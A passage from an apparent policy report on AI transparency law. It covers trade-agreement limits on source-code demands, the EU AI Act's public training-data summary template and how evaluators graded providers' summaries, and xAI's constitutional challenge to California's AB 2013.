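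The 2024 exemptions last until October 2027, so researchers can request an exemption again in the rulemaking for the following three years. A stronger request would identify a model on a device that researchers already possess, the lock that prevents them from studying it, and a test they cannot carry out in any other way. An exemption would allow them to circumvent the lock, but not to sell or distribute tools for doing so, and it would not require a company to hand over anything.

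### When a trade agreement limits the demand

Governments can require disclosure directly, but some have promised each other not to demand source code from foreign companies as a condition of entering their markets. They made these promises because of fears that a government might pass the code to a domestic competitor. The wording varies considerably between, for example, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP, and the Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the EU and the UK.

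| Agreement | What it prohibits | Exceptions for regulators | Exceptions for courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Requiring source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | A specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure | Judicial proceedings, with the same safeguards |
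| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Requiring the source code of mass-market software on the same conditions; software for critical infrastructure is outside the ban | None for access in general, though a government may require changes to code so that it complies with the law | Orders in patent disputes |
| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | Requiring source code, whether or not as a condition of market access | Competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online | Requirements by courts and administrative tribunals |

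The USMCA has the clearest exception for a regulator investigating a particular model. The word "specific" makes it less certain that a government could demand the code of every AI product before sale, although the words "inspection" and "examination" could support an argument that it can. The CPTPP covers regulators in less detail but also prohibits less. A regulator that investigates an incident after a product is on sale can argue that it is not setting a condition of sale.

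The EU-UK agreement has the widest prohibition, so its exceptions matter more. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office obtain source code. If the Office demanded code from a British developer, the EU might have to show that the demand concerned the safety of users online, a phrase that does not easily cover the risk that a model helps someone design a weapon. All three agreements also have general and security exceptions, but a government relying on one has to meet its conditions.

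These clauses bind governments, so they do not stop a developer from disclosing its own code. The EU-UK agreement states that companies and individuals cannot invoke it directly in domestic courts, so a developer that cites it to refuse a regulator's order is relying on one government to bring a dispute against the other, which may never happen. Public bodies have more freedom when they buy software, because USMCA and the CPTPP exclude government procurement from their digital trade chapters, and the EU-UK agreement lets a supplier grant access voluntarily under a procurement contract. An agency can make access to the code a term of the purchase to avoid another dispute like BOSCO over a private supplier's program.

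The United States, which negotiated such a clause in USMCA, withdrew its support for similar rules in World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate large technology companies.

None of the three clauses mentions model weights. On an ordinary reading, weights are not source code, because nobody writes them and they contain no instructions in a programming language. Article 19.16 of USMCA also covers algorithms, meaning defined sequences of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result, but it protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". A language model's code expresses the steps for multiplying the weights and choosing the next piece of text, but does not contain the values of the weights.

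A developer could reply that these steps produce nothing useful without the weights, and that the clause exists to protect this kind of valuable know-how. That purpose matters, but it doesn't easily override the words "expressed in that source code", so a demand for weights alone probably falls outside all three clauses. A regulator also needs software to run the weights, and a demand for that software could fall under the source code clause. The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting a compiled program, in machine code, or by testing the weights on the developer's own computers.

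### What the code reveals about a learned system

BOSCO's code is worth reading because a programmer had to write the eligibility rules into it. Suppose a discount is open to households that earn no more than €1,200 a month plus €300 for each child, but the program accepts only households that earn less than that limit. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from the code, without seeing any applications, that the program wrongly refuses households exactly at the limit.

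A language model has no comparable line for most of what it does. The code that runs it, which can be as short as a few hundred lines, turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of calculations that use the weights, and selects the next word or part of a word. Retraining can make a model that refuses to write malicious software start writing it, without any change to this code. The two versions behave differently because their weights differ, and neither version's code contains a rule about malicious software.

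The code used to train the model is more informative. It may show, for instance, that the developer rewarded answers users liked but did not separately reward accuracy, which would be a good reason to test whether the model flatters people who are wrong. Code around the finished model might show that a safety filter checks only English. A checker still has to run the system to find out how often either weakness affects its answers.

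Quintana Carretero accepts that even with the source code, it is hard to explain why a deep learning system (one built on a neural network with many layers) reached a particular decision, but he does not think this excuses secrecy. In his view, public bodies may not use such systems to decide citizens' rights unless they can explain the results effectively, so they should design the systems from the start so that outsiders can check them. BOSCO needed no machine learning. Tahirí Moreno argues that it is not an AI system under the AI Act because it has no autonomy and cannot adapt, although another Spanish scholar, Ponce Solé, disagrees.

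Public bodies could easily combine the two kinds of system. An agency might use a language model to read the income on an applicant's payslip and a conventional program to compare it with the legal limit. An outsider could check the comparison by reading the program's source code. To find out how often the model misreads payslips, they would have to run it, with the weights the agency uses, on payslips whose correct figures they already know.

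## Writing and checking the EU's public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Outsiders mostly depend on this summary to learn which books, websites or conversations a language model's training data came from, because the model's code can show how the developer processed the data but not its sources.

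According to Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. The recital suggests naming the main data collections and describing the other sources in prose. A provider doesn't have to list every work, but a single sentence about "publicly available data" isn't enough.

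The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the summary must be public by the day the model goes on the EU market. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

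### The template, field by field

The template, dated 24 July 2025, is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, including later stages when a developer adjusts how the model answers. It does not cover documents that the model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

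| Field | What the provider must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size and content | One of three size bands for each type of content, a general description, the languages and the latest collection date | The exact size and each source's share |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
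| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which types of content | The licensors, the works and the amounts |
| Other private datasets | Their names if these are publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
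| User data | Whether it trained on what users typed into the model or did on its other services, and which services | The amount, and anything about particular users |
| Synthetic data (made by another AI model) | The names of the models that made it, or a description if they are not on the market | The amount and the data itself |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or answers written by paid staff | Itemised details |
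| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs, and a general description of how it removed illegal content | Details of its filters |

The Commission asks for less detail about sources it thinks are more likely to be secret. It asks for almost none about licensed data, on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contracts and so already know about the licensing. That is reasonable for a newspaper group that negotiated its own licence, but less so for a freelance photographer whose agency licensed her pictures in bulk, because she may never have seen the contract.

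The summary gives more detail about public datasets, but the provider only has to name the large ones. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of the combined size of all the public datasets the provider used for that type of content. If the public text datasets add up to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the provider can leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. In an extreme case, it could train on 40 public datasets of equal size, each 2.5% of the total, and name none of them.

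The field for scraped websites matters most to publishers and is the hardest to interpret. Companies must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, so a company that scraped a million would name 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list must rank domains by size "in a representative manner" across types of content, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that companies did not know whether this meant one list or several, or how to measure size. If a company ranks everything together by file size, video sites could fill the list and push out a newspaper that supplied millions of words. Open Future, a European digital policy group, argued for a separate list for each type of content in its critique, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025).

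The same field has a larger gap, because it covers only sites that the provider scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit collects in dated batches, counts as a public dataset, so a provider can name Common Crawl without naming any site in it.

### What one size band leaves unknown

For text, the template offers three size bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest set in the middle band is 10,000 times the size of the smallest. If a provider used all of a publisher's 200-million-token archive, the archive would make up 20% of a 1-billion-token set but only 0.002% of a 10-trillion-token set. The provider would tick the same box in both cases, so the publisher could not work out the archive's share from the band, which it would want to do before negotiating a licence.

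The top band has no upper limit, so a provider could increase its training text from 12 trillion to 36 trillion tokens without changing its answer. Each band also covers all sources combined, so even with an exact total, the publisher could not tell whether the text came mainly from scraped news sites, licensed books or another model's output.

The top of the middle band is 1,000 times the bottom for images, and 100 times for audio and video. Maynard put the published summaries into a single dataset and concludes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that the template limits what any one summary can reveal, and that most of the value comes from comparing them.

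### How the Dublin evaluators grade a summary

The most thorough comparison is by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and the third at Mozilla. They split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider names its crawler and whether a link leads to the right dataset. Each question counts toward one of two scores. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

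An evaluator gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second evaluator checks the result. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* then multiplies each answer by a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much the missing information would matter. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that answered only the minor one would score 1 out of 26, or about 4%. The score excludes questions that do not apply. A score of 90 earns an A, 60 a C+, 50 a C and 40 a D+.

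In January 2026 the evaluators found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that looked like one. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The evaluators found nothing published on the template by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

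Enforcement seems to have changed that. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and by early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. It also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary and lacked one. It had graded 64 of the 80, and these scores come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*:

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
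|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | 97 (A+) | 97 (A+) |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | 86 (B+) | 96 (A+) |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66 (C+) | 47 (D+) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 (C+) | 53 (C) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58 (C) | 49 (D+) |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 53 (C) | 48 (D+) |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | 43 (D+) | 41 (D+) |

Small open developers hold most of the top places, which is good evidence that cost does not explain the large companies' vagueness. But openness may be easier for a developer that uses mostly public datasets and has no licensing deals to protect.

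The grades measure the quality of the document and are little evidence that its contents are true. The evaluators cannot see the training data, so they assume an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. They also treat optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers who volunteer more, so a provider can lose marks for omitting something the law doesn't require. A summary can also score highly because the template asks for little. Bria AI got 95 for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks almost nothing. The count of 46 missing summaries is preliminary, because another model's summary may legitimately cover some of those models.

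### Two summaries compared

The difference between a C and an A is clearest to a publisher. Suppose a regional newspaper wants to know whether its articles were used to train GPT-6 Astra or Apertus 1.5. It opens OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Both providers tick the top size band for text, but only the Swiss institute gives the actual figure, 17 trillion tokens.

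In the section on public datasets, the institute names 18 large datasets, links to nearly all of them, and explains how it filtered them. The newspaper can download one of these, a collection of web text called FineWeb-2, and search it for its own web address. It can then study the institute's filtering code to judge whether its articles would have passed the filters. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which of the dated crawls it used. The newspaper could find its pages in a crawl from 2019 and still not know whether OpenAI trained on that crawl.

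OpenAI describes the sites it scraped itself by category, such as "region-specific portals", although the template calls for domain names. It names its crawler, GPTBot, so the newspaper can block future visits. OpenAI dates the collection from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company did not exist until December 2015, so someone else presumably crawled the earliest material, but OpenAI does not explain this in the summary.

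OpenAI's answers on licences and users are harder to follow. The template offers "yes" and "no" for commercial licences with rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to archives. It ticked "no" for training on users' interactions with the model and "yes" for training on interactions with its other services, which include ChatGPT. The "no" may be accurate, since a new model has no users before its release, but a ChatGPT user who read only that line would wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained the model on ChatGPT interactions.

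The Apertus summary also has gaps. The institute ticks "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data but gives no details of either, while OpenAI names three of its models as sources of synthetic data. The evaluators still gave Apertus full marks for transparency in that section, which looks too generous.

Other large providers' summaries have many of the same weaknesses. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers cite Common Crawl without a version and that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Anyone checking a summary can start with those two fields, because vague answers there make most of the other answers impossible to verify.

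A checker should next look at the verbs. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. That sentence would be true even if OpenAI had used only one of these. In *GPT-5.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's evaluators marked down the same wording in an earlier OpenAI summary. A provider can avoid this by stating what it did, for example "we compared every image with a database of known abuse material and removed the matches".

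A reader should also check which models the document covers. The Commission allows a shared summary only if the content would be identical for each model. OpenAI applies its statements about the types and quantities of data to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", although the data for future releases can't be described yet. Google published one document for a family of models that it says it trained in different ways. Even the Apertus summary may not meet the Commission's condition, because two of the four models it names are versions tuned to follow instructions, which normally involves extra training data.

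### How the providers and the AI Office have responded

Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral did not reply. The evaluators sent their findings to the four providers that had clearly published a summary. Only the Apertus team had answered by the time the evaluators finished the paper. It accepted the criticisms and promised to use them in its next version.

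The Commission signalled early that it was willing to impose fines, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office is now investigating whether summaries comply, and that it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

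The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and order corrections, but it will not check work by work what the provider used. A missing domain list is therefore good grounds for a complaint to the Office, but the absence of a particular novel is not, because the template does not require the provider to name it.

### Would an itemised list reveal real secrets?

Before the Commission wrote the template, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued that providers' trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs" and that exact training content was very sensitive. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) replied by applying the legal test for a trade secret to each kind of information. In its analysis, web pages and downloadable datasets are not secret. A description of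 private data does not let a competitor rebuild the data, and it is doubtful that a rival could profit from knowing how a company anonymised its records. Gahntz contributed to this reply and later co-wrote the evaluation, so the evaluators are not neutral in the dispute.

A year later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) went further, arguing that the large developers all train on much the same public material, so complete summaries would list nearly identical domains and reveal no real secrets. This is plausible but hard to confirm until several large developers publish their lists. There is some precedent for publishing more. OpenAI disclosed the composition of GPT-3's training data, and Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* points out that Google DeepMind once published a model's top 20 domains.

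Open Future is probably right about domain names, but a list of every page could reveal how a developer filters its data. Common Crawl is public, so a competitor could compare the pages the developer kept with those it discarded, and train a program to imitate the choice. Developers spend heavily on such filters, and a filter that outsiders can't see could well meet all three parts of the test.

Several proposals would nevertheless require more than the template does. Open Future and Mozilla wanted the summary to list the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains for each type of content, weighted by how much each domain supplied. The European Parliament's non-binding 2026 report on copyright and generative AI calls for an itemised list of the copyrighted works a provider used. It also calls for courts to presume that a provider that failed to meet its transparency duties used a work, unless the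 provider can prove otherwise.

In the United States, California's AB 2013 requires only high-level summaries, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act would require developers to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in a training set, for a public database. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work subpoena the relevant records. Courts would presume that a developer who refused had copied the work.

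The TRAIN Act's approach protects secrets better, because the developer answers one owner about that owner's works and publishes nothing. The Commission already recommends a voluntary version, in which a provider tells a rightsholder on request whether it scraped a particular domain. Thousands of such answers could still be combined into a list of scraped domains, so a provider would need to check that each person asking controls the site. With that safeguard, the trade secret argument against answering is weak, and it would be sensible to make answering compulsory.

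### What copyright holders and individuals can do with a summary

For now, the summary is rightsholders' only routine source of information on whether a provider respected an opt-out, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026). Kochetkov examined 40 laws, judgments and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found none that creates a general duty, owed to authors, to acknowledge the use of their works in training.

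A rightsholder can use a crawler's name to block it, and the collection period to check whether an opt-out was in place at the time. If their domain is on the list, they have a reason to ask for a licence or begin a claim. If it is absent, they learn very little, since it may be among the 90% of domains left off the list or in Common Crawl. A listed domain does not prove infringement, because EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rightsholders still have to prove in a national court that the provider used their content and infringed their rights.

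An individual can learn from the summary that a provider trained on data from a service they use, which may prompt them to change their privacy settings or object. The summary does not show whether their own messages were included. To find that out, they need to use their rights under the GDPR, which the template does not replace.

### What a safety evaluator can learn

The collection date should help an evaluator check whether a model was trained on the test questions, because questions written after the last data collection can't have been in the training set. But OpenAI states only that "some data" for GPT-6 Astra dates from no later than 6 August 2026, which doesn't rule out later material. The Swiss institute gives 28 April 2026 as the cut-off for Apertus's main training stage, and an evaluator can search most of the named datasets for the questions.

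The list of languages can suggest where to test for weak safeguards, and the synthetic data field can show that a model learned from another model whose faults it might share. But these fields are of limited use to an evaluator. An evaluator assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would want to know whether it was trained on detailed virology protocols, and the provider is allowed to describe those as "scientific text".

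The field on removing material doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only illegal content and virology papers are legal. A developer that removed them to make its model safer doesn't have to mention it, and neither does one that added more to make its model better at biology, since the template explicitly leaves out choices made to increase capability. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a related criticism, that disclosure laws leave the practices and reasoning behind a dataset hidden. An evaluator who needs to know about the virology papers has to ask the developer or test the model.

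## Testing the claim that a disclosure law takes trade secrets

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish whether they cleaned or altered their training data, and why. The EU template does not require this information. Under the California law, a developer that removed virology papers to make its model safer would have to disclose, at least in general terms, that it had filtered its data for that purpose. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argues that the US Constitution prevents a state from making it publish its trade secrets.

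### What AB 2013 requires

A developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used to develop each generative AI system that it offers to Californians. The summary must cover at least these topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range;
4. the types of data points;
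5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose;
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
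12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

AB 2013 applies to systems released as far back as 1 January 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it covers free systems and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence, but has no exception for trade secrets. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

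The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), notes that AB 2013 does not require developers to publish weights or source code. The dispute is mostly about the term "high-level", which the law does not define. A developer could answer the first topic with "public websites" or with a list of 10,000 domains, and the text does not specify which is enough.

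### What developers posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published disclosures. OpenAI's covers its systems together and, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI gives about 2018 as the start of its data collection, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives 2013. The dates might refer to different things, such as when the company began collecting data and when the oldest material appeared online, but a reader can't tell. xAI's disclosure also uses broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

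An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings learns almost nothing from such a vague disclosure. But the vagueness also weakens the claim that disclosure destroys trade secrets. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) thinks it would be highly unusual for information as general as that in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures to count as a trade secret.

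xAI agrees about its own document. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it describes what it posted as a limited disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. Its complaint is that California might demand more.

### The order of March 2026

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. To get the injunction, xAI first had to show that it was likely to win, and he found that it had not done so on any of its three claims. He did not decide that AB 2013 is constitutional. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) makes the same point, and xAI can still win the case on better evidence.

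xAI did win on standing, its right to bring the case at all. California had argued that the company faced no real threat. According to PPC Land (2026), Bernal found the threat credible because xAI had complied only in part, wanted to disclose nothing further, and had received no promise from the state that it would not enforce the law. A developer does not have to publish its secrets, or wait for a penalty, before it can challenge a law like this one.

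### When a company can expect secrecy

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell a pesticide. Federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when reviewing competitors' applications.

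The Supreme Court found a possible taking only for data Monsanto submitted from October 1972 to September 1978. During that period, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data the company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on secrecy, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Before then, there was no such guarantee. After September 1978, companies knew from the amended law how the agency would use and disclose their data, and Monsanto submitted it anyway to get its products registered.

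The strength of xAI's claim also depends on timing. xAI began developing its models in spring 2023 and released Grok-1 that November and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the governor signed AB 2013. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025. For data it acquired after September 2024, xAI is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, since it knew the rule and could decide whether to do business in California on those terms. It has a better argument about the earlier models, because it could not undo their release and the law applies even to models no longer in regular use.

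Nobody had promised xAI secrecy in 2023. The company relies on the general protection that trade secret law gives every company, which is much weaker than the promise Monsanto had. Hattingh argues that with AI regulation at such an early stage, a developer could not reasonably assume it would stay free of disclosure rules.

xAI reads the case differently. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in a dispute over drug prices, it points out that pesticide makers had worked under heavy regulation for decades and the Court still found that they could expect secrecy. That is true only of the years when the law promised it. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) helps xAI more. In that case a federal appeals court in Boston protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists from a Massachusetts disclosure law, despite the industry's long history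 of regulation.

Judges in California have to follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, not the Boston court. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set prices. It held that companies in such a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect their secrets to stay confidential. California argues that xAI, too, should have expected regulation even though generative AI is new. This extends *Stolfi* a long way, because drug makers had been regulated in detail for generations, while AI developers had faced very little regulation by 2023.

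### Two kinds of taking

xAI makes its takings claim in two forms. The more ambitious is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, like seizing land for a road, for which the state must pay whatever its reasons. A trade secret is valuable only because its owner can exclude others from it, the company argues, so forced publication takes everything. Hattingh knows of no one who has won a trade secret case this way, and in *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the theory to trade secrets.

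The other form is a regulatory taking, in which a court weighs the owner's economic loss, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. The third factor decided *Monsanto*. xAI has a realistic argument here, but it must first show that AB 2013 would force it to reveal a trade secret it owns.

xAI failed at this first step. It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning and refining them, were trade secrets. It described its precautions in detail: confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and by time, security alerts and simulated break-ins. These are good evidence that xAI guards its data, but xAI did not identify anything in the data that competitors lack.

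In its main example, xAI explained that many developers train on legal material from court websites, while "some may use less obvious sources", such as the legal website Justia, and gain an advantage. It did not allege that it used such sources itself. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but PPC Land reports that he found no allegation that xAI's datasets were unique, that they differed meaningfully in size from competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order, in which he objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

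xAI also cited protective orders that courts had issued for training data in other cases. These are weak support, since a judge can restrict access to evidence without deciding that it is a trade secret.

### Compelled speech and the three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. How strong a justification the state needs depends on the kind of speech, and courts use three tests:

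| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel speech | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

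*Zauderer* concerned lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no fee if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the advertisements to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale, as an advertisement does, and that an account of training data proposes nothing. Bernal followed *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit had treated information about a product as commercial speech if it helps buyers make decisions. He concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

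xAI came closest to winning on that test. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data to compare models. But he found too little evidence on whether California was demanding more than it needed, and he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of success, which is less than the likelihood required for an injunction.

California argues that the summaries are too general to reveal a secret, which answers the takings claim, but also that they contain enough to help people choose a model, which answers the speech claim. These arguments are in tension, though both are plausible for some topics. A user may care a great deal whether a model was trained on personal information, and a yes or no tells competitors very little. The two arguments are harder to defend together for the sources and sizes of training data, because the detail that would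 help an illustrator could also help a rival.

xAI also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain categories of content. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, replies that those reports revealed companies' opinions on divisive political questions, whereas AB 2013 asks for facts about a product in the developer's own words. This distinction works for nearly all twelve topics. The second, on how the data furthers the system's purpose, comes nearest to asking a company to justify itself, but it is hard to see much political controversy in the answer.

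### Vague terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI complained that AB 2013 defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", and that its list of topics is open-ended. PPC Land reports that Bernal was unconvinced, partly because xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint. He noted that a list can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He accepted that it may be unclear whether the law covers systems a company licenses from others, but xAI had not alleged that it operated any such systems.

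The uncertainty about what "high-level" means is more serious, and it affects the takings claim too. The law firm Goodwin notes that xAI acknowledges in its complaint that the law does not specify how much detail a summary needs. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether the law requires a company to disclose any particular secret. An official statement that broad categories are enough would remove most of xAI's grievance, but it would also make the law much less useful to the illustrator.

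### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March 2026 (case No. 26-1591). Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises one of its better points. Bernal had acknowledged that satisfying consumers' curiosity is not a sufficient state interest, but, in xAI's account, he then refused the injunction by speculating about what California might someday demonstrate.

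On 15 July, California answered that factual information to help consumers choose between AI systems is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Several groups supported the state a week later. CAIDP filed with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of researchers, who argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. CAIDP had already argued that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. Even under AB 2013, a developer could truthfully say that it "filtered data for quality and safety" without revealing what remained.

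The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another supporting brief, which argues for a relaxed standard of review. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology asks specifically for *Zauderer*. xAI replies that the Supreme Court has used that test only to correct misleading advertising, but the Ninth Circuit applied it more widely in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019). Under *Zauderer*, California would not have to prove that its rule is no more extensive than necessary, the point on which Bernal found the evidence thin.

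The judges heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

The effect on other laws depends on the court's reasoning. If the court agrees only that xAI described its secrets too abstractly, the ruling will affect few other laws. If it applies strict scrutiny, companies could challenge many other laws that require them to publish facts about their models. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear this outcome. The Supreme Court could also change the result by overturning *Stolfi*, as xAI urged in March, although California could still rely on *CTIA*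 and similar rulings.

### How a company could make a stronger claim

Suppose a developer buys 30 years of maintenance records from a group of airlines under a confidential contract. Its model diagnoses engine faults better than competing models, and almost nobody outside the company knows why. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets. If the developer names the airlines, its competitors will know what kind of data to buy and who sells it.

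This developer could prove each part of its claim. The contract would show that the source is confidential, and tests of the model with and without the records would show how valuable the records are. The developer could cite the exact topic in the law that requires the disclosure. If it signed the contract before September 2024, it could also argue that it invested before California changed the rules.

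California's best answer would be that "aircraft maintenance records from a commercial supplier" is a sufficient description. The developer would then lose its takings claim but keep its secret. Other companies would also know how much detail the law requires, so a specific claim can be worth making even if it fails.

### How a legislature can draft against the claim

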